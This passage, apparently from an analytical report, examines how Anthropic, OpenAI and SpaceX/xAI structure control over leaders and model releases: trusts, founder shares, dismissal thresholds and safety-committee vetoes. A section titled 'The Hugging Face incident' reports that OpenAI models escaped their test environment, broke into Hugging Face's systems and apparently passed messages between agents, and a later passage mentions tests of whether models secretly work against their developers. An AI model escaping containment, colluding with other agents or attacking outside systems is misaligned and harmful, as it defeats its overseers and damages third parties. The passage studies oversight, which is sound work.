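Anthropic's trust has no such overlap built into its design, but its power over the board grew in stages. When Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, it promised the trust a majority of the board by September 2027. According to Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, Anthropic announced on 14 April 2026 that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, and that directors appointed by the trust now formed a majority. For more than two years before that, the trust's appointees could not have outvoted the rest of the board. Kingston gives only a qualified yes ("Kinda") to the question of whether the trust really elects a majority.

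According to the October 2026 prospectus in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove the Class T directors, which allows for exceptions. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi describes one of the trust's four seats as "trickier" than the others. If the trust fully controlled only the other three of the board's seven seats, it would be one short of a majority. The prospectus also counts the trust's majority in authorised seats rather than filled ones, so if one of the four were empty, the remaining directors could split three against three.

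Because the trust elects most of Anthropic's board, the company counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and is exempt from some of the usual requirements, including a fully independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, the sister of chief executive Dario Amodei, on that committee, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Nominating committees normally look for new directors, so if the trust relies on this one for candidates, the Amodei family will have some influence over who becomes a director and might have to judge Dario Amodei.

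Once most of the founders have left and the Class F share has ended, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, with staggered three-year terms. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic after that. But the staggered terms could weaken the trust. Unless Anthropic's charter lets it keep removing directors without cause, it might have to wait up to three years to remove one who had done nothing provably wrong.

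Anthropic has also planned for Class T stock passing to a holder with no commitment to its mission. KSL reports that the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. This protection is weak, because the balancing duty is loose and the new holder could choose directors whose idea of balance suited it.

### Who the trustees are

The trust should have five trustees, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Trustees choose their own successors. Under the terms Anthropic published in 2023, they served one-year terms. Short terms let the trustees decline to reappoint an unsatisfactory colleague instead of dismissing them. They may also discourage a trustee from pressing for a confrontation with management if the other trustees would rather avoid one and will vote on that trustee's reappointment within months.

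The trust's chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health. Anthropic lists the trustees' fields as AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. According to thezvi, the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". If that's right, the trustees would need help to judge whether a model's tests were adequate, and many of the people best placed to explain those tests work for the chief executive.

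It is less clear that a more technical group would do better at removing a leader. OpenAI's board in 2023 included Sutskever and Toner, who understood the technology, but it failed to prepare for the reaction to Sam Altman's removal. People who had run large organisations might have anticipated that reaction.

### From the guardian to the chief executive

If Anthropic's trustees lost confidence in Dario Amodei, and they decide by simple majority, three of the five would have to agree to act. They would then replace any of the four Class T directors who wouldn't vote to dismiss him. The founders fill the other three board seats, and both Amodeis are directors, so all four Class T directors would have to attend the meeting and vote for dismissal. The motion would fail by four votes to three if one of them voted against it, and on a tie if one were absent. At least seven people would therefore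 have to agree, three trustees and four directors, whereas four people were enough to dismiss Altman in 2023.

Even then, Amodei might stay on the board. If his seat is one of the three that the founders fill, the trust has no vote on it, and any four founders could keep re-electing him.

OpenAI's path needs about as many people. In the example with two outsiders on a Foundation board of eight, five Foundation directors have to agree. Three of those five already sit on the company's board of six, so they need one more vote there. They could get it by replacing one opponent with an ally, for a total of six people. Without overlap, the five Foundation directors would need four new or willing directors on a company board of that size, for a total of nine. Overlap thus reduces the number of people needed when the guardian is already divided about the chief executive, but it also makes the guardian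 less likely to be independent of the company's board.

After Altman's dismissal, worried investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there. He said it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. He was right at least about the trust, which in 2023 did not yet elect a majority of the board. It now does, so four Class T directors could legally dismiss Amodei as abruptly as OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. An important remaining difference is that Anthropic's directors must give some weight to investors' money, which OpenAI's nonprofit directors had no obligation to protect.

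Delay is the most obvious weakness of going through directors. A guardian whose current directors won't act has to find new ones willing to join the board of one of the world's most valuable companies and dismiss its chief executive. Directors have a duty to inform themselves, so the new ones should look at the evidence before they vote. A newcomer who dismissed the chief executive on the first day at the trustees' request would risk a lawsuit. Finding new directors and giving them time to review the evidence takes weeks, and at a listed company the departure of several directors soon becomes public. OpenAI's directors took Altman by surprise in 2023, but a guardian that has to replace directors first can hardly avoid warning the chief executive.

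The second obstacle is lack of information, and its seriousness depends on whether management is honest. OpenAI's Foundation has the better access on paper. The chair of its safety committee may attend all meetings of the company's board and board committees, and receives the material that directors regularly get, plus anything further they get about safety. The Foundation can also call on the company's research, models and employees where it reasonably needs them for its mission, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. OpenAI wrote this as a right to support, but a determined Foundation could perhaps use it to question engineers directly. The right to observe meetings is less useful against a dishonest chief executive, because an observer hears the same false account as the directors.

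Anthropic's trustees have a right to notice of certain actions. For other information, they probably rely heavily on the directors they have appointed. One of these, Narasimhan, sits on the board's safety and risk committee, where he is well placed to hear of a problem. But he cannot simply act as the trust's agent. He has the same balancing duty as every other director, and he might sincerely conclude that Amodei should stay. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that the company has warned investors that the trust's interests may differ from theirs. A Class T director could feel torn between the trust and the investors.

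The staff would also have views on a dismissal, because the listing has given them a good deal to lose. The Tech Portal reports that most existing stockholders have to wait up to 180 days before selling freely, although non-founder employees could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day. A dismissal during that period would threaten the value of shares that employees mostly couldn't yet sell, leaving them in a position uncomfortably similar to that of OpenAI's staff in November 2023.

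A guardian may never have to go through the whole procedure. Because directors know that the guardian can replace them, a private conversation might be enough to make them confront a chief executive or ask for a resignation. But the threat works only if the guardian could keep its power if challenged. Before Anthropic filed its prospectus, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule the trust. On thezvi's reading of the filing, the founders can now overrule it if the employees join them. A chief executive who saw the trustees preparing to replace directors would then have good reason to ask for those votes before the trustees acted.

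## Terms that protect leaders or cancel the guardians

OpenAI and Anthropic gave guardians power over their boards, but both have also adopted terms that make this power harder to use against a leader. OpenAI has reportedly raised the vote needed to dismiss its chief executive. Anthropic has given its founders a fixed majority on general stockholder matters, and it has an override, which lets stockholders cancel or change a guardian's powers. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, has no special share for a guardian and protects its chief executive more completely than either OpenAI or Anthropic.

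### A higher vote to dismiss the chief executive

Under bylaws that OpenAI adopted in October 2025, dismissing the chief executive takes two thirds of the commercial company's non-employee directors, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). An invented clause to that effect:

> *The Board may remove the Chief Executive Officer only by the vote of at least two thirds of the Directors who are not employees of the Company.*

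The claim comes from David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who analysed OpenAI's governance as Musk's expert witness in the 2026 trial. Musk wanted the court to remove Sam Altman, so his side had a motive to make Altman look entrenched. But OpenAI's lawyers knew the bylaws and could easily have exposed a false number, so the two-thirds figure is probably right.

Schizer compared the new rule with the old one, which required only a simple majority of the nonprofit's board. OpenAI changed both the required fraction and who counts towards it. The higher fraction makes less difference than it seems to, because votes come in whole numbers and the chief executive no longer has a vote. The table assumes that the chief executive is the only employee on the board and that every director votes.

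| Non-employee directors | Votes for two thirds of them | Votes for a simple majority of them | Votes for a simple majority of the whole board, chief executive included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 7 | 6 | 6 |

With six non-employee directors, two thirds and a simple majority are both four votes. With eight, two thirds is six votes and a simple majority is five. The last column is the fairer comparison, because a chief executive who is a director can vote against the dismissal in an ordinary board vote. On boards of these sizes, the two-thirds rule requires at most one more vote than an ordinary board vote does.

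The rule would not have prevented Altman's dismissal in 2023. Four of the nonprofit's six directors, exactly two thirds, voted to dismiss him, including all three who did not work for OpenAI. If the rule had required only the votes of two thirds of the non-employee directors, any two of those three could have dismissed him without Ilya Sutskever's vote.

The rule matters more when directors are absent. Under Delaware's default quorum, three directors on a board of nine could dismiss the chief executive at a meeting of five. If OpenAI's bylaw counts all non-employee directors, as the reported wording suggests, the same board would need six votes, and an absence would have the same effect as a vote against dismissal.

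Supporters of a higher vote usually argue that dismissing a chief executive does lasting damage, so a board shouldn't do it by a margin of one. A nearly unanimous board can also better withstand pressure from angry staff and funders. But three directors out of eight can then keep a chief executive whom the other five no longer trust. The reported rule also applies whatever the grounds for dismissal, so it protects a chief executive who lied about safety tests as well as one who missed a sales target.

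The OpenAI Foundation can probably get round the rule by replacing directors, if its own board is willing. Suppose four of eight non-employee directors want to dismiss the chief executive and four do not. The Foundation could replace two of the opponents with people who favour dismissal, which would give the six votes required. It might also avoid weeks of recruiting by removing two opponents and leaving their seats empty, since four of the remaining six would be exactly two thirds. This second approach works only if the bylaw counts directors in office rather than authorised seats, and if enough directors attend for a quorum.

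If the charter lets the board amend the bylaws, a simple majority of directors might also be able to delete the bylaw and then dismiss the chief executive under the ordinary rule. Careful drafters prevent this by requiring a two-thirds vote to amend the bylaw as well.

The overlap between the two boards is a harder problem for the Foundation, because company directors who support the chief executive can also vote at the Foundation. In the earlier example, the Foundation's board of eight had two outsiders, and the company's six directors already needed four votes for a dismissal. The two-thirds rule does not change that number, whether or not the chief executive is one of the six. OpenAI's choice of people for the two boards therefore probably protects Altman more than the bylaw does.

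### SpaceX and a single founder's veto

Musk controls SpaceX because he controls the vote of its Class B shares. According to SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these shares have ten votes each, and their holders are also "entitled to elect a majority of our board of directors". Class A shares, which the public can buy, have one vote each.

Because each Class B share carries ten votes, someone who owned just over one eleventh of all the shares, all of them Class B, would outvote all the Class A holders combined. The right to elect most of the board depends only on the Class B vote, so Musk could lose his majority of the combined vote and still choose most of the directors.

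Under these terms alone, directors whom Musk had chosen could still dismiss him as chief executive before he had time to replace them. SpaceX has reportedly prevented this with a term that allows only the Class B holders to remove Musk, so in practice he would have to vote for his own removal. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor who studies corporate governance, has reportedly called this uncommon. Normally, a board can dismiss even a founder who holds most of the votes, although the founder can then replace the directors.

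The argument for such a term is that investors are buying the founder's judgment and should not be able to interfere with it. Someone who thinks Musk is the best person to run SpaceX might accept that. But the term does not account for people outside the company. If xAI released a dangerous model on Musk's orders, SpaceX's directors could object or resign but could not remove him. Anyone else who wanted to remove him would need a court or a government to do it.

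### Anthropic's founder share

Anthropic has also protected its founders from public stockholders, but it has divided the power among all seven of them. The single Class F share carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote and belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are the co-founders.

Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that the 50.1 per cent is a proportion, not a fixed number of votes. If the other shares carry 1,000 votes, the Class F share carries about 1,004. If Anthropic sells more stock and the other shares then carry 2,000, the Class F share carries about 2,008. Anthropic's founders therefore keep their voting power when the company issues shares, which would ordinarily dilute it.

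The seven founders also have votes of their own. According to Financial Express, each kept about 3.2 per cent of the Class A stock after the offering, or 1.6 per cent of the total vote. Together they would therefore control about 61 per cent of the general vote if they all agreed, but the rules for the Class F share let each founder vote personal shares as he or she likes.

The main difference from SpaceX, where no colleagues can outvote Musk, is that the founders decide by majority vote how to use the Class F share. Some decisions need a higher threshold. Four other founders could outvote Dario Amodei and, if the Class F share elects him to the board, deny him his seat. He and his sister Daniela have two of the seven votes and would need two more to stop them.

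How much this is worth depends on how independent the seven are of one another. They left OpenAI together in 2020, and The Straits Times describes them as a bloc that has stayed united since. Four of the other five run parts of the company, such as computing and science, and the fifth leads the Anthropic Institute. Anyone voting against Amodei would be opposing their chief executive and, in most cases, a friend of many years. But they know more about Anthropic's models than almost any outside director could, and their similar stakes mean none depends on another for money. The group will probably tolerate a good deal from its leader, but if four of them did turn against him, others would take it very seriously.

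If Anthropic's founders can't reach a majority, the Class F share is generally voted in proportion to the Class A holders' votes, subject to a quorum. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a newsletter by a deal lawyer, expresses surprise that Anthropic's lawyers let the public break the tie. The seven founders can't tie on a yes-or-no question unless someone abstains, but six could, so the rule will matter more once a founder leaves. Public stockholders could decide a general vote only when the founders are split this way. Otherwise, Anthropic warned them in a passage quoted by Protos, they cannot swing one "regardless of how they vote".

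The founders' Class F stock was a late addition to the prospectus. Legal 500 compared the seven drafts and found no such stock in the first, which left control with the trust. In September 2026 Anthropic asked its stockholders to approve the new arrangement, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cites people familiar with the matter as saying the aim was to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders. Legal 500 advises founders to settle such terms before a listing. Cloudflare's founders tried to add control seven years after their company listed and are now defending the move in a Delaware court.

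Anthropic has warned investors that its structure could make it harder for stockholders to vote out directors, according to UA.News. It also warned that it might delay or abandon business opportunities for the sake of its public benefit, even if that lowers its share price, NDTV Profit reports.

The Class F share has no expiry date. If fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes back the share for nothing, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end the share.

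The check that seven founders provide could therefore weaken long before the share expires. While all seven remain, it takes four to decide. If only three remain, two can direct 50.1 per cent of the vote for as long as all three stay. If only one remains and the share keeps its vote during the transition, that person would control it alone for up to 540 days. During that time, this Anthropic founder would have nearly as much power over general stockholder votes as Musk has, although the trust would still choose most of the board.

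### The override of Anthropic's trust

The founders can't remove the trust's directors with the Class F share. To do that, someone would have to change the trust's rights, and Anthropic's terms have long allowed this without the trustees' consent if enough stockholders agree. An invented clause of this type:

> *The holders of at least 85 per cent of the voting power may amend or end the rights of the Class T stock without the consent of the Trustees.*

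The threshold in Anthropic's earlier charter reportedly began at 75 per cent and later rose to 85. An automated check of the charter's text by Longterm Wiki (2026) dates the increase to November 2025, a year after the charter's "Final Phase-In Date". It also lists the 85 per cent vote as one of the charter's options, so another combination of votes could have been enough.

Morley and colleagues, who helped design the trust, explain that the override protects stockholders from the trustees, and that the threshold rises because the need for commitment grows as the technology becomes more powerful. They call the trust "a kind of modest experiment". It makes sense to keep a way out of an experiment, and to make it harder to use once there has been time to see whether the experiment works.

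Raising the threshold from 75 to 85 per cent reduces the stake needed to block an override from just over 25 per cent to just over 15. This gave the founders a good deal of influence even before they had special votes. Just before the listing, they held about a quarter of the Class A stock. If votes under the earlier charter were spread similarly, outside investors could not have reached 85 per cent without the support of some founders. A chief executive threatened by the trustees would also have needed the investors' support to override them.

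The listing appears to have changed this. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. The employees' votes come from Class E stock, which Anthropic issues to staff other than the co-founders. This stock has no economic value and carries votes only on certain matters. Libnanews confirms that changing the trust's share has its own conditions, separate from those for ordinary votes, but gives no figures, so the 85 per cent may no longer apply.

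Employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, probably because people who make such pledges are expected to put the mission ahead of profit. That may be partly true, but someone who plans to fund malaria nets or AI safety research with Anthropic stock still has a good reason to want the stock to rise. Early employees presumably own more stock, so those who pledged it will have more votes than recent recruits. They have probably also worked with the founders the longest.

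If thezvi is right, the override has moved from investors towards insiders. Jesse Fried explains the original arrangement as a way to reassure investors. That explanation would then fit less well, because the trustees would have more to fear from the founders and staff than from public stockholders. The founders are also the people the trustees are most likely to want to remove. Amodei would have one of the seven votes on whether to use the Class F share against trustees who were trying to dismiss him.

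Employees would have a real say in the outcome, and OpenAI's experience suggests they might side with the chief executive. In 2023 nine in ten of its staff backed Altman within three days of his firing. They could only threaten to give up their jobs, whereas Anthropic's staff could vote against the trust and keep theirs. They might still decline to do so, particularly if the trustees had shown them evidence that the chief executive had concealed a danger. A trust that wanted to keep its power would therefore have to start early to persuade the staff as well as the directors.

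The trustees might be able to act first. They can replace directors by voting a single share, while their opponents would have to organise a stockholder vote among founders and several thousand employees. New directors could perhaps dismiss the chief executive before that vote took place. But stockholders could still vote later to cancel the trust's powers, and directors who expected this might hesitate to act for the trust.

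Class E stock disappears when the Class F share does. The trust keeps its right to choose directors after that, and any remaining way to change its powers can no longer depend on the founders' special vote. The trust is therefore easier to overrule while the founders run Anthropic than after most of them have left. This suits a company that trusts its founders and worries about their successors, but it gives much less protection against a founder who becomes less trustworthy.

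### Careful leaders and careless ones

A defender of all these terms would say that a careful leader needs protection from impatient investors and from rash guardians. The guardians at OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's were arguably rash. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* quotes Anthropic's reason for planning for the end of the trust's share, which is to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Nobody knows how a trust like this will behave in a crisis, and a company that could never correct it would be taking a large risk.

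On an unfavourable reading, the terms leave a removal power on paper but make it unusable, as AI Lab Watch suspected of Anthropic's trust. Investors also don't always oppose caution. Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg controls through extra votes, agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety. According to The Straits Times, it had for years resisted investors who tried to raise such issues at annual meetings. In such a company, protecting leaders from investors also shielded them from people asking for more safety.

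These terms would be just as strong if the founders' character turned out to be worse than expected. Supporters of founder control can reply that Anthropic's founders care about safety in a way that most executives do not, and that may well be true. But thezvi, who takes the danger from AI seriously, thinks the prospectus plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Some of that is probably the caution of lawyers writing for investors.

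The favourable reading is most plausible for the Class F share. The share prevents public investors from choosing three directors but does not affect the trust's majority, so it protects the founders from the market without giving them control of the board. OpenAI's two-thirds bylaw is also fairly easy to defend, because it adds little to what a board would need anyway.

The override is much harder to defend if the founders and staff can use it. A company that fears rash trustees has good reason to let someone overrule them, but the founders are poor judges of whether the trustees are being rash when the dispute is about a founder. Anthropic could partly fix this by excluding the vote of any founder the trustees were trying to remove. The other six would still be deciding about a close colleague, so a stronger rule would require consent from stockholders with no connection to management.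 That would give some power back to the investors the founders wanted protection from, but only over whether the trust keeps its powers.

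## Committees that can stop a model release

A board may think its chief executive is good at the job but wrong about one model. Dismissal would be an extreme response, and OpenAI's experience in 2023 suggests that it could easily fail. A release veto can stop the model without removing the chief executive. Boards already have a similar power over acquisitions. A chief executive who can hire thousands of people without asking anyone usually needs the board's approval to buy another company, and stays in the job if the board refuses.

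OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a model release. It is a committee of the Foundation's board, so the commercial company's directors can't abolish it.

### What OpenAI's committee may do

The nonprofit's board set out the committee's authority in September 2024, a year before the restructuring, and the California Attorney General's memorandum preserved it. The committee oversees how OpenAI handles safety and security when it develops and releases models. It can require measures to reduce a risk, including halting the release, even if the model falls within the company's own risk thresholds. Management makes the final decision on those thresholds, but loosening them would not reduce the committee's authority. The Foundation must notify the attorney general before it makes any material change to that authority.

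The memorandum also promises the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, under a contract between the company and the Foundation. An approval right is stronger than a veto because of what happens when the committee does nothing. Under a veto, a release goes ahead unless the committee objects. An invented approval clause would reverse this:

> *The Company shall not release a Covered Model until the Safety Committee has approved the release in writing.*

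With this wording, a busy or badly informed committee holds up a release by default. OpenAI has not published the contract, so it isn't clear which version it has. The word "effective" may mean only that the committee can get the outcome it wants in practice. The attorney general receives the contract and any material amendment, so at least one outsider can check the wording.

If the company ignored the committee, the Foundation could sue for breach of contract or use its power to replace the company's directors. Either step would need the support of people who sit on both boards. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year after the restructuring, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors are also directors of the company. The exceptions are the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, and Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety and joined in September 2026.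 Stokel-Walker reports that Christiano is also a non-voting observer on the company's board. The memorandum requires only the committee's chair and one other Foundation director to stay off the company's board, and it does not require that other director to join the committee. Everyone on the committee except its chair could therefore be a director of the company whose release they are reviewing.

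### The duty to consider only the mission

OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and this rule also covers the committee's members. A director who opposed delaying a release because the delay would upset investors before a share sale would be breaking the rule.

Directors can still consider money if they think it serves the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A director could sincerely believe that revenue from a new model pays for safety research, or that a delay would give the lead to a less careful rival. The rule excludes stockholders' profit as a goal but can't exclude it as a means to the mission, and a court would struggle to tell from the minutes which a director had in mind.

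The memorandum describes the duty as one for the board and the committee, and doesn't mention officers. But at OpenAI the chief executive, Sam Altman, makes the release decision. He is also a director, but he presumably makes that decision as an officer, and it is uncertain whether the duty applies to him in that role. The duty applies most clearly when the board or the committee reviews his decision.

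### From test results to a release decision

OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) sets out the steps that come before a release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reported that the company was rewriting it, but OpenAI does not seem to have published a replacement.

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Staff first run automated tests, each with a score, set in advance, that suggests the model may have crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI's framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three areas, which are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or economic damage in the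 hundreds of billions of dollars. A Critical model could create a new kind of threat.

The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders. It decides whether the model has crossed a threshold and can ask for deeper testing, such as trials by outside experts. If the group rates the model High, it reviews a second report on safeguards, which might include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring its users. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards.

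The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. The advisory group is in a weak position to resist because the chief executive or designee appoints its members and chair, the members serve one-year terms, and leadership can decide without the group. The framework states that the group has no power to "filibuster".

The committee is the last step. It can observe the process, review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision "where necessary". Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that OpenAI's framework is out of date on this step. OpenAI wrote it when there was only one board, so it doesn't mention the separate company board or the committee's own power to halt a release.

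As the framework is worded, the committee reviews a decision management has already made, and the release goes ahead unless someone reverses that decision. If the unpublished contract does require approval, the release has to wait for it. Either way, most of what the committee reads about the model comes from people who work for the chief executive.

The chief executive also makes the final decision on changes to the framework, after a recommendation from the advisory group. The framework allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to admit this publicly, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The committee could still refuse such a release, which is a good reason for it to have a power that doesn't depend on the thresholds.

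### How the committee has used its power

The best public evidence comes from Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, who testified in the Musk trial on 12 May 2026. He said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", according to live coverage by Field and Lopatto (2026). Not For Private Gain quotes more of the transcript, in which Kolter said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or data before its final review, and that these requests had also delayed the model. He added that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

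This was sworn testimony, but it also helped OpenAI's defence. Kolter did not publicly identify the models, and the reasons for the delays are unknown. Some of the delays may predate the memorandum, since the committee already had its powers in 2024.

The informal delays may be more informative than the formal ones. They suggest that the committee looks at models before release, which fits a right to approve releases better than a right to review them afterward. They also suggest that at least some members read the material closely enough to find it incomplete. The lack of pushback is harder to interpret, because management may respect the committee, or the committee may have asked only for delays that management could easily accept. There is no known case of the committee stopping a release that the chief executive insisted on.

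Management also delays models itself. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar", according to a quote in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reported that researchers at the company had raised the concerns. Having a committee may make managers more willing to listen to such warnings, because they expect questions later, but nobody outside the company can measure that effect.

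### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the internal test environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took about a week to realise its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, according to Not For Private Gain.

There had been earlier signs. In May, staff noticed that AI agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but did not understand the significance. In late June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping the tests "was not required". The company fixed one problem in early July and resumed testing days later. Not For Private Gain concludes that the details strongly suggest the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. "Foreseeable" may be a little harsh on the people who saw the warnings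 one at a time, since warnings look clearer afterwards. But there were at least two points, in late June and early July, when someone with authority over testing could have ordered a longer stop.

A release veto would not have prevented the harm, which came from a test. The committee also has wider oversight of model development, but OpenAI has not said publicly whether it told the committee about the earlier containment failures or whether the committee took part in the decision to resume testing. The company did say that the committee would oversee the investigation, so the committee would be partly reviewing its own judgment if it had known about the warnings and let testing continue. If it had not known, its right to information did not get it the warnings it needed.

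Managers may hide things from the people who hold a veto. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, testified that the old board lacked a "high degree of confidence that we were informed", according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*. Managers also can't pass on what they haven't understood themselves, as the Hugging Face incident suggests, so a committee that relies entirely on them will share their blind spots even if everyone is honest.

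Staffing makes this worse. The committee consists of part-time board members, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help it oversee the company, although it has hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The Foundation can borrow company staff, so the committee may have more help than outsiders can see, but those staff would be checking their own employer. Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it doesn't have to publish much.

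OpenAI also hasn't explained what counts as a "safety and security" matter. The phrase might cover only the severe harms in the Preparedness Framework, or it could include children's use of ChatGPT, a training method that makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, or a military contract. Not For Private Gain asks whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The approval right and the mission-only duty both depend on this phrase, so a narrow reading would limit both. Publishing the relevant part of the contract would settle much of the question.

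### Anthropic and the other developers

Anthropic's prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on a release. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for testing and safeguarding models, left the decision to the chief executive and a designated officer, who had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The board of any Delaware company can forbid a release by an ordinary vote, whether or not the prospectus mentions a veto, so the trust's four directors could together stop a model without dismissing anyone.

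Unlike OpenAI's directors, they would have to give stockholders' losses some weight. The trust's right to notice before the transfer of a sufficiently capable model is much weaker than a veto. An ordinary release, in which customers use a model without receiving a copy of it, may not count as a transfer. Even with notice, the trustees could only try to persuade the directors or replace them, and finding a new director takes much longer than releasing a model.

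Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members include Vas Narasimhan. Such a committee can examine a model more closely than a full board can. The board decides whether the committee can stop a release or only advise, and a board can usually take back authority it has delegated. The authority of OpenAI's committee is more secure, because the committee belongs to a different organisation and the attorney general must be told of changes to its powers.

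Fried and Reiter did not list Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI among the companies with guardians, so these companies' checks on a release are probably internal. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's safety framework required an internal governance body to accept a written safety case before general release of a model that had reached a dangerous capability level. Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, each have a controlling founder as chief executive. A board committee at either company could object to a release, but the founder could eventually replace the directors on it. That power would also limit any committee set up under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which all three developers signed.

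### When a veto works better than dismissal

A committee can stop a release at a single meeting, without recruiting directors or finding a new leader for the company. Staff have much less reason to revolt than if their leader were removed, because a delay of a few weeks doesn't threaten most of the value of their shares. If the committee made a mistake, it can admit it and let the release go ahead. A veto therefore suits the common case where people have doubts about a model but no proof.

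A veto blocks only one model at a time. If a chief executive misleads the committee about a model's tests, the committee can refuse that release, but the same person will report on the next one. If the committee has stopped several releases because it no longer believes what it is told, only a power to remove the chief executive can solve the problem.

OpenAI has begun to admit outside evaluators who could provide a second source of information. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in November 2026. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, testing whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to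 remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's earlier pledge of access equal to an employee's. For the committee, a more important question is whether the assessors can come to it directly. A public report that arrives months later is little use to people deciding about a release this week.

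The remaining weakness is that many of the dangers arise before a release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal use and public release as separate stages with their own safeguards, but the committee's powers are clearest at public release.

| Stage | What the Preparedness Framework requires | What the memorandum gives the committee |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Security controls at High; at Critical, a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Oversight and the power to require risk reduction; perhaps approval |
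| Use inside the company | For High cyber models, safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale use | Oversight and the power to require risk reduction; perhaps approval |
| Public release | At High, safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk | Approval and an express power to halt |

The memorandum does not make clear whether the committee can halt a training run. It lists halting a release as the furthest step the committee can require, and a company lawyer could argue that halting a training run goes further. The Foundation's lawyer would answer that the committee oversees "model development" and that its approval right covers any action relating to safety. The Foundation's argument seems slightly better, but a committee facing a deadline would not want to depend on it.

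The rule for Critical models had its first real test in 2026. Version 2 required OpenAI to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but left specifying them for later. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had noted this gap. In August, the company paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework* reported. It restarted that run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared Astra the first of its models to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks.

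OpenAI had not yet updated the framework, though it had listed protections for Astra, such as isolated testing and closer monitoring. Not For Private Gain calls these improvised. OpenAI could reply that the rule required it to specify its safeguards, which it had now done, but not to put them in a particular document. Both may be right, so the rule did little to constrain the company. If the committee had held a right to approve training, OpenAI would also have had to convince the committee.

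The committee has little legal support here. Under Californian law, OpenAI can be penalized for breaching its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain says that this framework applies largely to models released outside the company and leaves out the promise to stop at Critical. OpenAI (2026) maintains that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond current law. Those extra practices cover training and internal use, and they depend mostly on the company's willingness to follow them.

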